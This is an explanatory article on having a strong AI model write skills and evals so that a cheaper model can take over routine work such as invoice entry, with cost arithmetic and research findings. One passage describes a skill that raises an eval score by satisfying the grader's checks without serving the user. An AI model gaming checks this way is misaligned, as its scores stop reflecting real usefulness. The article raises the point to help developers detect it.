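# Using a strong model to build an evaluation and a cheaper model to run the task

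## The procedure and its parts

Companies increasingly use AI language models for routine office work, such as sorting messages or copying figures from documents into a database. A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. The most capable models cost many times more to run than small ones, but a small model may do a narrow daily task well enough if it has exact instructions. Some developers now have an expensive model (the strong model) work out how to do the task, write the instructions and write tests. They then test a cheaper model with those instructions and, if it passes, use it for the daily work. The cheaper model may be a smaller commercial one or an open-weight one, which anyone with suitable hardware can run because its developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that its behaviour depends on.

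The main incentive is price. Developers usually pay for commercial models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its top general model, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices of $0.10 and $0.50 for the company's smallest model, one eightieth as much, for inputs of up to 100,000 tokens.

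That gap changes quickly. The previous Haiku cost $1 and $5 (Willison, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026), and the top model then on sale cost only ten times as much. In November 2026 Anthropic cut its top price by a fifth (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Strong models are getting cheaper elsewhere too. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) described a price war among the large AI companies and their Chinese competitors. A developer's estimate of the saving may therefore change considerably within months.

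Even model sellers recommend small models for simple work. In *Which Claude model should you build with?*, a guide on Anthropic's developer blog, Osmani (2026) recommends Haiku 5.5 for classification and high-volume extraction. For agent tasks that a company runs repeatedly, such as reviewing or drafting, Osmani suggests the mid-priced Sonnet 5.5 because "Well-defined, repeated tasks rarely need a bigger model." A developer still has to check whether this general advice holds for a given task.

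### An invented example: supplier invoices

For example, a wholesale company receives thousands of supplier invoices a month, as PDF files and scans. Somebody has to record each one in the ledger, the company's record of what it owes and to whom. Each entry lists the supplier, the invoice number, the date, the amounts, an expense code and the bank account to pay. The company wants a model to read the invoices and write the entries.

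A wrong total is an ordinary failure because somebody usually notices the over- or underpayment when the supplier's next statement does not match, and a later payment corrects it. The failure is severe if the bank account is wrong, since the money goes to a stranger and the company may never get it back. The stranger may even be a fraudster who sent a copy of a genuine invoice with a different account number.

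### From the strong model to the cheaper one

The strong model first does the task itself. It works inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, runs its steps and collects its output. A language model can only produce text, so the harness opens the PDF, passes the contents to the model, runs any program the model requests and saves the finished entry. A model that works through a task this way, over several steps and with tools, is an agent. The harness also keeps a trace, a full record of the model's steps, tool calls and results, so that the developer can see where a wrong figure came from.

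Starting with the strong model makes it easier to tell a failure of the model from a failure of the setup, according to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*. If even the strong model misreads the scans, the company should probably check its scanner before it considers other models. The same guide notes that some organisations instead start with the cheapest model and move up until the quality is good enough.

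The strong model writes a skill from this work. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that a model loads when a task needs it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) advises developers who are working on a task with the model to ask it to record in a skill the approaches that succeeded and the mistakes it commonly made. For the wholesaler, the skill would include where to find the expense codes and what to do with an unfamiliar bank account.

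The strong model also writes an eval, which is a set of test cases and the graders that score a model's output on them. A grader decides whether an output passes. It may be a program, a person or another language model, called a model judge. In *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals*, a guide from the AI company OpenAI, Kundel and Chua (2026) describe an eval as a prompt, then a run that the harness captures along with the files it produced, then a small set of checks, and finally a score that the developer can compare over time. They advise writing down what counts as success before writing the skill, so in practice work on the eval often starts first.

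Some developers have the same model write both documents. The investor Tunguz reports in *the pi agent skill distillation* that a frontier model writes the skills for the small models on his computer and the evaluations that grade them. This saves a great deal of labour, but if the strong model gets one of the wholesaler's tax rules wrong, the error can end up in both the instructions and the expected answers. A cheaper model that repeats the error will then pass, so somebody who knows the ledger has to check the expected answers.

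Next the cheaper model runs the eval with the skill loaded. The strong model's success with the skill is poor evidence that the cheaper model will succeed. *Model Downgrade Testing Hardens Agent Skills* (Phoenix, 2026) points out that a large model can get past broken references and conflicting directions by guessing what the writer meant, so gaps in a skill often appear only when a weaker model uses it. The strong model can then read the traces of the failed cases and repair the instructions.

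The strong model can also repair the agent's program. Understanding Data's *Use an Expensive Model to Build a Cheap Agentic Runtime* gives one developer's prompt for this. The strong model runs the cheap agent 50 times on inputs of every type, sorts the wrong outputs into classes and rewrites the program until each class of error can no longer occur. It never answers the task's questions itself. After many rounds, the agent may perform better on the sample than on new work, so developers hold back a final test set that stays unseen while they write the skill and choose the model.

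The gate is the rule, fixed in advance, for which eval results allow the cheaper model to be used. ClawHub's *Llm Eval Router*, a published tool, has a simple gate. It runs a local model and a commercial one on the same tasks, has several model judges score the local output, and promotes the local model if its mean score reaches 0.95 after at least 200 runs. Relying on a mean would be dangerous for invoices. If a correct entry scores one and a wrong entry zero, a model could send ten of 200 payments to the wrong account and still reach 0.95. The wholesaler needs one limit for ordinary errors and a separate, much stricter one for errors in bank accounts.

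If the cheaper model passes, it takes over the daily invoices. The developer keeps checking samples of its work, and the harness sends doubtful invoices to the strong model or a person, which is called escalation. In *I Stopped Paying Frontier Prices to Re-Explain Myself to a Forgetful Agent*, the developer Zander promises that when a skill is moved to a model at a tenth of the price, "The output will not drop." An eval can support such a promise only for inputs that resemble its test cases and errors that its graders can detect.

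### A skill file and a test case

Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published format for skills, a skill is a folder that contains at least one file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a description, and instructions in ordinary prose follow. The wholesaler's might look like this:

```
---
name: invoice-to-ledger
description: Reads a supplier invoice and writes one ledger
  entry. Use for invoices and credit notes from suppliers.
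  Do not use for quotations, reminders or statements.
---

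## Steps
1. Read the invoice number, date, currency, net amount,
   tax, total and bank account.
2. Find the supplier in references/suppliers.csv. Take the
   supplier ID, expense code and bank account from there.
3. Run scripts/check_total.py on the three amounts.
4. If the bank account on the invoice differs from the one
   in suppliers.csv, leave bank_account empty, set status
   to "hold" and give the reason in one sentence.
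5. Write the entry as shown in references/entry-format.md.

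## Special cases
- Credit note: enter the amounts as negative numbers.
- Supplier not in the list: set status to "hold".
```

When the agent starts, the model loads only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens. It reads the rest of SKILL.md when a task matches the description, and the Specification recommends keeping that part under 5,000 tokens. It opens the supplier list and other files in the folder only when it needs them. This shortens the input, which the company pays for on every invoice. However, the model can now also fail by not recognising that the skill applies or by not opening the right file.

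The script in step 3 does a sum that a model could attempt on its own. A script gives the same answer whichever model runs it, so the two models can no longer differ on any operation that the strong model moves into a script, provided that the cheaper model runs the script and passes it the right numbers.

Most of the other lines record the company's own rules, which no model could guess. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* calls skills of this kind "encoded preference" and contrasts them with skills that supply a technique the model lacks, such as placing text correctly on a PDF form that has no fillable fields. A later model may learn the technique and no longer need the skill, but the wholesaler's rules stay useful as long as they match what the company does.

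One test case for this skill could be an invoice from a known supplier with an account number that is not in the list.

```
id:     invoice-017
prompt: Enter the attached invoice in the ledger.
file:   invoice-017.pdf

expected entry:
  supplier_id:     S-0412
  invoice_number:  2026-1183
  date:            2026-11-12
  expense_code:    6200
  currency:        EUR
  net:             1240.00
  tax:             235.60
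  total:           1475.60
  bank_account:    (empty)
  status:          hold

checks:                            grader        if it fails
  bank_account is empty            program       severe
  all other fields match           program       ordinary
  check_total.py ran               program       ordinary
  reason mentions the new account  model judge   ordinary
```

A program can compare the fields with the expected entry and search the trace for the command that ran the script. Kundel and Chua recommend such checks as the first layer, because they are fast and a developer can see exactly why one failed. The sentence of explanation has no single correct wording, so a model judge reads it. Kundel and Chua have such a judge fill in a fixed form, with a pass or fail and a note for each requirement, so the harness can add up the results.

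### Fine-tuning, routing, compression and prompt optimisation

The basic procedure leaves both models' weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the task. If the cheaper model fails the eval, a developer can fine-tune it and run the eval again, and the strong model can do much of that work. *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes a skill that Claude uses to choose the hardware, submit the training job and publish the finished model. A skill is easier to correct than a set of weights because a bookkeeper can read it and change a line.

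Routing means choosing a model separately for each request. Tunguz's *ai execution routing* describes a design in which one component labels the request, and a router then uses the label and a few other features, such as complexity and past success rate, to pick a tier of models. A strong model can also make the choice. Willison (2026) told the coding agent Claude Code to decide which lower-power model should handle each coding task. The substitution procedure instead uses measured results to choose a model once for a whole kind of task. The two methods work well together because eval results can supply the success rates that a router needs, and escalation is a simple form of routing.

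Compression produces a smaller or faster version of a model, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits, removing weights, or training a small model to imitate a large one. Engineers call the last method distillation. Tunguz uses the same word for his skills, although his system passes text between the models. A compressed open-weight model can serve as the cheaper model. The developer should then run the eval on the compressed version itself, because compression can change a model's answers.

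Prompt optimisation, the most closely related method, searches for the wording of instructions that scores best on a set of examples, usually without changing the model. Repairing a skill until the cheaper model stops failing is effectively prompt optimisation, and a developer can use an automatic optimiser for that stage, as long as the optimiser never sees the final test set. Anthropic's skill-creator, a tool for writing and testing skills, already does this for skill descriptions. It tries a description on sample prompts and suggests edits, and Anthropic reports that triggering improved on five of the six public skills it tested.

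### Origins of the skill format

Anthropic introduced Agent Skills on October 16, 2025. The idea came from a prototype that Barry Zhang, who co-wrote the announcement, wanted to use to show that Claude Code could do general work as well as programming. Zhang said the team had realised that a command line and a file system were all they needed (quoted in Willison, 2025). On December 18, 2025, Anthropic published the format as an open standard so that a skill written for one company's agent could run in another's. By January 2026, Kundel and Chua were describing skills for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that used the same SKILL.md file.

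The October 2025 announcement expressed the hope that agents would create, edit and evaluate skills on their own, and tools for this followed within months. Hugging Face's *We got Claude to teach open models how to write CUDA kernels!* (January 28, 2026) presented upskill, which uses large models to generate and evaluate skills for smaller ones. In the same year, Anthropic extended skill-creator to write evals, run each test in a clean context, and record the pass rate, time and tokens used. It can also compare two versions of a skill, or runs with and without the skill, using judges that are not told which output is which. Anthropic built these functions mainly for authors who want to check whether a skill still works after an edit or with a new model, but a developer who wants to replace an expensive model can run the same tests on a cheaper one.

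## Choosing a task and working out the saving

A developer pays for the skill and the eval at the start and recovers the money a few cents at a time. The task therefore has to come up often and stay much the same. If the cheaper model saved $5 on each quarterly report, it would take thirty years to recover $600 spent on the skill and the eval.

Someone must also be able to check the output. In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, Mane (2026) distinguishes labor, or carrying out something already specified, from judgment, or deciding what is correct. If nobody can write the acceptance check before a step runs, Mane counts the step as judgment and leaves it to the strong model. Invoice entry is labor because a bookkeeper can write down the right entry before any model sees the invoice. Deciding whether to pay a disputed delivery charge is judgment. Two good bookkeepers may disagree,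 so a developer has no expected answer to test against. Most open-ended work has the same problem.

Routine tasks can contain judgments that are easy to miss. Mane gives the example of an instruction to update a configuration file to match, which leaves the model to work out which of two values somebody intended. Similarly, some invoices show one total for prompt payment and another for payment after thirty days. The cheaper model will enter one of them, and the ledger will look correct even if it is the wrong one. The wholesaler can remove the judgment by stating in the skill which total to use.

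Finally, the company should be able to undo a failure. It can correct a wrong expense code, but it often can't recover a payment sent to the wrong account. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a system with similar limits, which turns the traces of repeated agent tasks into mostly fixed programs. The system sets aside any kind of request with fewer than five traces, and it produces no program if the traces leave an irreversible action unclear. One of the two tasks they tried failed for that reason. A task with an irreversible step may still suit the procedure if a person keeps that step, so the wholesaler's model can write the ledger entries if a person releases the payments.

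### Replacing model calls with code

Some steps may not need a model. The developer Haldar had a skill that searched old blog posts every day for one worth sharing again and drafted a LinkedIn post about it. On every run, the agent read the instructions, planned the search and kept track of its progress. Haldar gave a powerful model the skill and the traces of past runs, and had it write a Python program for everything except choosing the post and writing the draft. The new version used 94% fewer tokens and took 87% less time with the same model. Haldar thought the quality was essentially the same, but this is one person's impression of one workflow.

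In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 87 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with skills. An agent did each task once, and the same model then turned the trace into programs, with written steps wherever the task needed judgment. Repeating the request took 81% fewer tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, at about the same score. Over the whole set, the savings made up for the tokens spent on conversion after 1.1 repeats with Sonnet and 1.5 with Opus. When the model wrote the programs without a trace, from only the skill and the request, writing and running them once typically used 1.24 times as many tokens as following the skill, partly because the model guessed wrongly about the inputs it would find. A developer should therefore let the agent do the task before converting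 anything.

Using code can also reduce quality. When Ni and colleagues changed the requests, the programs still saved 70% to 87% of the tokens, but three of them contained fixed values from the original request and gave wrong answers. An invoice program with this fault could apply one supplier's tax rate to every invoice. In *Workflow-Localized Mechanism Learning* (2026), a compiled version of a skill used 85% fewer tokens but kept only 40 of an agent's 46 successes with the same skill. The eval should therefore cover the program as well as the model.

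At the wholesaler, ordinary code can fetch the attachments, look up the supplier, compare the bank accounts and add up the amounts. If a supplier sends its invoices as structured data, code can read those too. The model then only has to read the PDFs and scans and explain why an invoice is on hold.

### Cost per successful task

For the calls that remain, a model's listed price is a poor guide to what it will cost to run. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. In 21.8% of the 252 comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more. Google listed Gemini 3 Flash at 78% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, yet Gemini cost 22% more over all the tasks. Reasoning models produce thinking tokens before they answer, and the customer pays for these as output. On one mathematics problem that both models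 solved, Gemini used more than 11,000 thinking tokens and GPT-5.2 about 500. When Chen and colleagues excluded thinking tokens from the cost, the number of these reversals fell by 70%. A revised version of the paper, which covers 12 tasks, reports reversals in 32% of comparisons.

A reversal is less likely when the price gap is very large. GPT-5.2 cost only four and a half times as much per token as Gemini 3 Flash, while the gap between Anthropic's smallest and top general models is eightyfold. Developers can also set many models to reason less. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. The models' cost rankings changed from task to task, however, so the wholesaler has to measure both models on its own invoices.

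The measurement should include the skill, because its instructions add input and can change how the agent works. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found that runs with a skill used, on average, 1.91 times as many tokens as runs without one. The median was 1.09, but one task used 22 times as many. Cost also depends on the harness. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews research in which the same model building the same software feature cost 2.5 times as much in one harness as in another. In another study it cites, removing 38% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra turns to look for what was missing. Failed attempts also tend to cost more than successful ones, because the agent keeps rereading files and trying again.

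To find the cost per successful task, the developer adds up everything spent on a batch of tasks, including retries, failed attempts and escalations, and divides by the number done correctly. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) gives a simple version, the cost of one attempt divided by the probability of success. A model that costs $0.05 an attempt and succeeds half the time costs $0.10 per correct answer, and the cost is infinite for a model that never succeeds.

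That formula assumes that the model can retry until it is right. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object that repeated attempts at the same question do not reliably produce a correct answer. A model that misreads a smudged total may well misread it again. The harness also retries only when a check detects the failure. An undetected error goes into the ledger, and the formula leaves out the cost of finding and correcting it later.

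Zellinger and Thomson therefore include the harm from errors in the cost. The full cost of a task is the cost of the model, plus the error rate times the price of an error, plus the waiting time times its price per unit of time. A slow model could be expensive in a customer chat, but the wholesaler can process its invoices overnight, so waiting costs it almost nothing.

### The invoice calculation

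Suppose the wholesaler has measured both models with the skill loaded. The strong model costs $0.40 an invoice and the cheaper one $0.05. The cheaper model escalates 10% of invoices to the strong one, and the wholesaler pays for both models on those, which adds $0.04 to the average invoice. Auditing adds another $0.01, enough for the strong model to redo one invoice in forty.

```
strong model, per invoice         $0.40
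cheaper model                   - $0.05
escalation, 10% of $0.40        - $0.04
auditing                        - $0.01
                                  -----
saving per invoice                $0.30

cost of building the skill and eval         $600
invoices to break even: $600 / $0.30  =    2,000
```

At 4,000 invoices a month, the wholesaler recovers the $600 in about two weeks. More escalation would not change this much. If the cheaper model passed 20% of invoices to the strong model, the saving would be $0.26 per invoice and the break-even point about 2,300 invoices. Heavier checking can eliminate the saving. Mane warns of a "verification tax" when the strong model has to read everything the cheaper one has read. If the wholesaler had the strong model redo every invoice as a check, it would pay more than if it had never switched.

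The order of the steps also matters. If ordinary code first cut all these model costs by 94%, as in Haldar's workflow, the cheaper model would save less than $0.02 an invoice. The company would then have to process more than 33,000 invoices, over eight months' work, to recover the same $600. Model prices may well have changed by then, so the company might do better to keep the strong model and skip the rest of the procedure.

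Changes to the task add further costs. If a new tax rule requires $150 of repairs to the skill and the eval, the company has to process another 500 invoices to recover the money. If a task's rules change every week, the company may never recover its costs.

### The largest affordable loss of quality

The calculation so far assumes that the cheaper model makes no more errors than the strong one. Suppose a bookkeeper paid $30 an hour takes ten minutes to correct an ordinary failure, so that each one costs $5. If the cheaper model causes three extra failures per hundred invoices, even with escalation, they cost an average of $0.15 per invoice and halve the saving. If each failure costs $10, the saving disappears and the company never recovers the $600.

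Switching saves money only if the extra failures cost less per task than the saving. Their cost per task is the extra failure rate times the cost per failure, so the largest affordable loss is the saving per task divided by the cost per failure. For the wholesaler, this is $0.30 / $5 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The table assumes that the strong model fails on 3% of invoices and the cheaper one on 6%.

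| Cost per failure | Strong model, with failures | Cheaper model, with failures | Saving per invoice | Largest affordable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.43 | $0.16 | $0.27 | 30 points |
| $5 | $0.55 | $0.40 | $0.15 | 6 points |
| $10 | $0.70 | $0.70 | none | 3 points |
| $50 | $1.90 | $3.10 | loss of $1.20 | 0.6 points |

The 30 points in the top row are not realistic. If another 30 in every 100 entries were wrong, the bookkeepers would stop trusting the ledger and check every line, and each failure would cost far more than $1.

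A loss of 6 points would use up the whole saving and leave nothing to pay for the $600 build. If the wholesaler expects to process 10,000 invoices before it replaces the cheaper model, the build costs $0.06 an invoice. That reduces the saving to $0.24 an invoice and the break-even loss to 4.8 points. The company should set the margin in its gate below 4.8 points, or it will have little reason to switch.

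The cost per failure is usually the hardest figure to estimate, and it varies by type of error. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design* uses the example of an invented company that checks a million expense receipts a year. An audit costs $2, and failing to audit a receipt that needs it costs $30. The first version of the system got 85% of merchant names wrong, mostly through differences such as capital letters, but these errors had no apparent effect on which receipts went to audit. It also missed about half of the handwritten crosses that mark a receipt for audit. Even if only 1% of receipts had a cross, those misses would cost $75,000 a year. A developer who counted every wrong field equally would fix the merchant names first.

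Zellinger and Thomson advise companies to use the most powerful model available for serious work, because its price is small compared with the harm from errors. They found that, if speed did not matter, sending every difficult mathematics question to a large model usually beat trying a small one first once a mistake cost more than $0.10. More recent results are more favorable to cheap models. In *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), pairs of models with escalation were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. The gap between strong and weak models is also probably wider on hard mathematics than on invoice entry. Still, at $5 a failure, the wholesaler's case depends on a difference of a few points, which it cannot know before running the eval.

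### A separate limit for severe failures

An average cost per failure works badly when a few failures are very expensive. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* gives an example from customer service. Each case that the AI solves saves $20, and most failures cost $40 because a person has to take over. In 5% of failures the customer leaves, which costs $1,000. The average failure therefore costs $88, of which $50 comes from customers leaving, and the company breaks even if the AI solves 81.5% of cases. If customers left after 10% of failures instead, the break-even accuracy would rise to about 87%. It depends heavily on how often customers leave, which a short trial measures poorly because it happens rarely.

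The wholesaler's position is worse. If a payment to the wrong account loses $20,000, the $0.30 saved on each invoice covers only one extra loss in about 67,000 invoices. A test set of a few hundred invoices is too small to show that the cheaper model fails that rarely.

The size of a single loss also matters. Zellinger and Thomson price a mistaken medical diagnosis at about $333, by multiplying a $500,000 malpractice payout by the roughly one in 1,500 chance that an error leads to one. A large hospital group can budget with that average because it has many patients, but a small company may not survive its first large loss, even if the average loss is low.

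The wholesaler's separate limit for wrong bank accounts should therefore be zero in the eval. The company also needs protection that does not depend on the model, such as a program that compares account numbers and a person who approves every change. In the customer service example, OpenAI kept a person in charge of fraud cases and used the AI only as an assistant.

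## Writing the skill and fitting it to the cheaper model

The invoice calculation used an assumed failure rate of 6% for the cheaper model. The true rate depends partly on the skill, which a developer can change far more easily than the model. A skill based on the strong model's work can make the cheaper model do worse, so the developer usually has to revise it to correct the mistakes that model makes.

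### From a trace to a skill

Hugging Face demonstrated upskill on a difficult programming task, writing CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Its engineers first worked through the task with Claude Opus 4.5, giving it instructions, checking the results and adding links to documentation, and then exported the trace. A bookkeeper at the wholesaler could go through a few dozen invoices with the strong model in the same way. If the model books a delivery charge under the wrong expense code and the bookkeeper corrects it, the trace will contain the mistake and the rule for booking delivery charges.

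The model then turns the trace into a skill. The developer can ask for one in the same session, give the trace to Anthropic's skill-creator in a new session, or use upskill. For the wholesaler, the upskill commands might be:

```
upskill generate "enter supplier invoices" --from ./trace.md
upskill eval ./skills/invoice-to-ledger/ --model haiku --model sonnet
```

The first command writes the skill and some simple test cases. In Hugging Face's sample, these cases only check whether the answer contains a given word or number. The second command runs each model on test cases with and without the skill. The CUDA skill was about 520 tokens long and contained mostly facts that take time to look up, such as the code number a build file needs for a particular chip.

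In Hugging Face's sample output, a compressed version of the open-weight model GLM-4.7-Flash rose from 40% to 85% with the skill. The skill made some open models more accurate but not others. Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, improved on both accuracy and token use. Claude Opus 4.5 used more tokens for no clear gain, so Hugging Face advised against using the skill with that model, which had helped to create it. An earlier version of the skill, written from existing documentation, had lowered the performance of some models or raised their token use.

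Running every model with and without the skill is cheap and catches a harmful skill early. The developer should also check in the traces which model ran. A user commented under Hugging Face's post that it was easy to test the wrong model because the short option for choosing one meant something else in the underlying program, which responded to "haiku" by writing a poem.

### How often model-written skills help

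Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, tested model-written skills in five domains (household chores in a simulation, spreadsheets, software repair, web search and the use of software tools), which gives a better idea of how often they work than a demonstration on one task can. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba attempted a set of training tasks in each domain. Five of them also wrote skills. The sixth and smallest, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-9B, could not reliably follow the procedure for writing one. The writer noted up to three patterns of success or failure in each trace, then merged its notes into one skill of at most 3,000 characters. The model that had produced the traces then attempted new tasks with and without the skill, three times each.

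The skill raised the score in 75% of the 150 combinations and lowered it in 25%. Researchers call such a loss negative transfer. Some of the changes were smaller than one point and may be due to chance, but the risk clearly varied by domain. Skills lowered the score in 13% of combinations for spreadsheets and for software repair, and in 47% for household chores.

Models that were better at a task did not reliably write better skills for it. GPT-5.4 had the highest spreadsheet score without a skill, 37.2%, yet its skills gave the smallest average gain, 1.7 points. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 25.0% without a skill, but its skills added 5.9 points. *SkillGen* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The small models Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5.4-nano wrote the best skills on two of its benchmarks. The wholesaler could therefore have several models draft a skill from the same traces, then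 test all the drafts.

The strong model may still be the best source of the traces. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write two spreadsheet skills, one from GPT-5.4's traces and one from Qwen3.5-9B's. The skill from GPT-5.4's traces helped all six models, by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while the other gave modest gains and harmed some models. Qwen3.5-35B gained 9.5 points from the skill based on GPT-5.4's traces, but 5.5 points from one that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from Qwen3.5-35B's own traces. This is only one pair of skills in one domain. In a separate test on three domains, skills written entirely from failed attempts did worst, but the best mix of successes and failures varied, which is a reason to keep both kinds of trace.

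Human experts can write skills that substantially raise pass rates. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills written by people. Reviewers had rejected skills that gave away the answer to a particular task. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The average rose from 19.1% to 33.3% on finance tasks and from 40.5% to 53.0% on office work.

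The agents did worse when they wrote their own skills before each task than when they had no skills. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.1 points, GPT-5.5 lost 11.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11.5, although all three gained at least 18 points from the human-written skills. Some generated skills presented false information as certain. In other runs, the agent never found the skill it had written, or writing it took effort away from the task, so the losses partly reflect how Li and colleagues set up the test.

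These agents had no trace to work from. Models seem to write much better skills when they have outside information. In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches documentation, code repositories and the web before writing a skill, then refines the skill against tests it generates. On an earlier version of SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 25.5% without a skill, 23.9% with one it had written from memory, 43.6% with one from the new system and 44.5% with human-written skills. GPT-5.2's scores under the same four conditions were 25.0%, 32.2%, 42.1% and 44.8%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues because the benchmark's tasks and skills changed between versions (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

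No website lists the wholesaler's expense codes, so if its rules exist only in a bookkeeper's habits, the company could record the bookkeeper at work. *Work2Skill* (2026) turned 350 screen recordings, with mouse clicks and keystrokes, into skills. Four models gained 4.7 to 10.5 points on 64 personal office and everyday computer tasks by using skills they had written from the recordings. The skills also helped when details such as a travel date changed, which suggests that they contained more than the original sequence of clicks.

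### What to put in the skill

Long skills don't seem to work better than short ones. In SkillsBench, tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained about 20 points, while tasks with the most comprehensive documentation gained 0.7 points. Length may not be the cause, because the harder tasks may have had longer skills. Li and colleagues also examined the 13 tasks on which skills lowered the average score. In these tasks, the skill prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced a better approach the model would otherwise have used, or sent the model to a tool it could not debug. They recommend that a skill state its limits and give a simpler fallback. The wholesaler's skill does this by putting an invoice from an unknown supplier on hold.

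Reading two skills is a poor way to choose between them. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to pick the more effective skill from each of 151 pairs, and it was right 46.4% of the time. When the true difference was at least five points, it picked the better one only 15.8% of the time. Rewriting a skill as a numbered list, bullet points, a checklist or prose had no measurable effect.

The better skills tended to explain why attempts fail, give specific steps and list dangerous actions to avoid. When GPT-5.4 judged the pairs on these three features, its accuracy rose to 73.8%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues found the features by comparing skills from the same experiment. The more convincing evidence is that adding the features to the skill writer's instructions improved the skills in all nine combinations of model and domain they tried, by an average of 1.55 points.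 Asking for general qualities such as clarity, completeness and conciseness lowered the average by 0.59 points.

One of the spreadsheet skills warned that a formula that a program writes into a file isn't calculated until a spreadsheet application opens the file, and told the model to calculate the result in Python and write the number instead. GPT-5.4 gained 14.7 points with this skill, but only 4.3 with another that offered advice such as "resolve the contract before coding".

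However, the advice about formulas suits a test that reads the saved numbers. A customer who wants totals to update when the figures change needs the formula. A skill can therefore raise the eval score by satisfying the grader's checks without helping the person who uses the output. A bookkeeper should read the skill for such instructions and for wrong rules, but only running the model with the skill can show whether it helps the model.

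### Steps that the strong model adds by itself

A skill can be accurate and still fail with a cheaper model. Strong models often take steps that aren't in the instructions, such as reopening a finished file to check that the right cells changed. A cheaper model that follows only the written steps will skip that check. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a method to find such steps and add them to the skill.

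Both models attempt the same 20 or so training tasks with the same skill. The strong model gets up to five attempts at each task. If it never succeeds, the method drops the task because there is no successful trace to compare with the cheaper model's. Another model rewrites each task's two traces as lists of steps. Each step gets one of six roles (setup, execution, validation, recovery from an error, output or other) and a short label describing the action. Processing both traces together makes it more likely that the same action gets the same label.

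For one of the wholesaler's invoices, the lists might look like this:

```
strong model                       cheaper model                  cost
setup:     load skill              setup:     load skill          0
execution: read the fields         execution: read the fields     0
validation: compare bank account   (no such step)                 1
validation: run check_total.py     validation: look over total    0.5
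output:    write entry             output:    write entry         0

---
distance                                                          1.5
divided by all steps: 1.5 / (5 + 4)                               0.17
```

The method pairs steps from the two lists in order, choosing the pairing with the lowest total penalty. A pair's penalty is 0 if role and label both match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the label matches, and 1 if neither does. Each unpaired step adds a penalty of 1. Dividing the total penalty by the combined number of steps in the two lists gives a distance between 0 and 1, where 0 means the procedures are identical.

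The distance helps show where the models differ, but a low value does not mean that the cheaper model succeeds. In Lan and colleagues' spreadsheet test, the original skill brought GPT-5.4-mini's procedure closer to the strong model's, cutting the distance from 0.227 to 0.111, but the cheaper model's pass rate fell from 48.0% to 39.5%.

A model decides what to change by looking for five kinds of gap. The table gives an invented example of each and the usual fix.

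| Gap | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The model never compares the bank account | Require the step and define when it is complete |
| Weak step | It looks over the total instead of running the script | Give a more exact instruction, forbid the shortcut or require a stop if the result is wrong |
| Extra wrong step | It converts euros to dollars | Forbid the step |
| Wrong order | It chooses the expense code before finding the supplier | Change the order |
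| Wrong skill | It fails to load the invoice skill for a credit note | Extend the skill's description |

The method groups similar gaps across tasks, because a patch for one invoice may not help with others. It patches a gap that appears in at least one failed task, or in at least two tasks that the cheaper model still passed. For example, if the model skipped the bank account comparison on two legitimate invoices and passed both, the method would patch the gap before it led to a payment to the wrong account.

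A model then edits the skill, and the cheaper model reruns the training tasks. If a patch doesn't reduce the number of failures, the next patch must use a different kind of instruction. If failures increase, the editing model first removes or narrows the harmful change. This continues for up to six rounds, and the developer keeps the version that scores highest on 30 separate validation tasks.

A patch can change what the model does without fixing the problem. In one spreadsheet run, an early patch got GPT-4.1-mini to recalculate the file after editing it, but the model then often treated a successful recalculation as proof that the work was right. On one task it checked cells in row 4 when the answer belonged in row 3, and on another it only confirmed that the file existed. The next patch proposed a more specific check: reopen the file, read the cells named in the request and the first and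 last rows that changed, then read one row that should not have changed. For the wholesaler, the instruction "check the bank account" would be similarly weak. "Compare every character with the account in suppliers.csv" would make the model less likely to stop early, and a script that made the comparison would be better still.

### What the repairs achieved

Lan and colleagues tested the method on spreadsheet requests from online forums (SpreadsheetBench), questions about old US Treasury bulletins (OfficeQA), and data analysis (DABench). GPT-5.4 was the strong model for the two GPT minis, and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was the strong model for the two small Qwen models. The original skills all helped the strong models. The table shows pass rates in percent.

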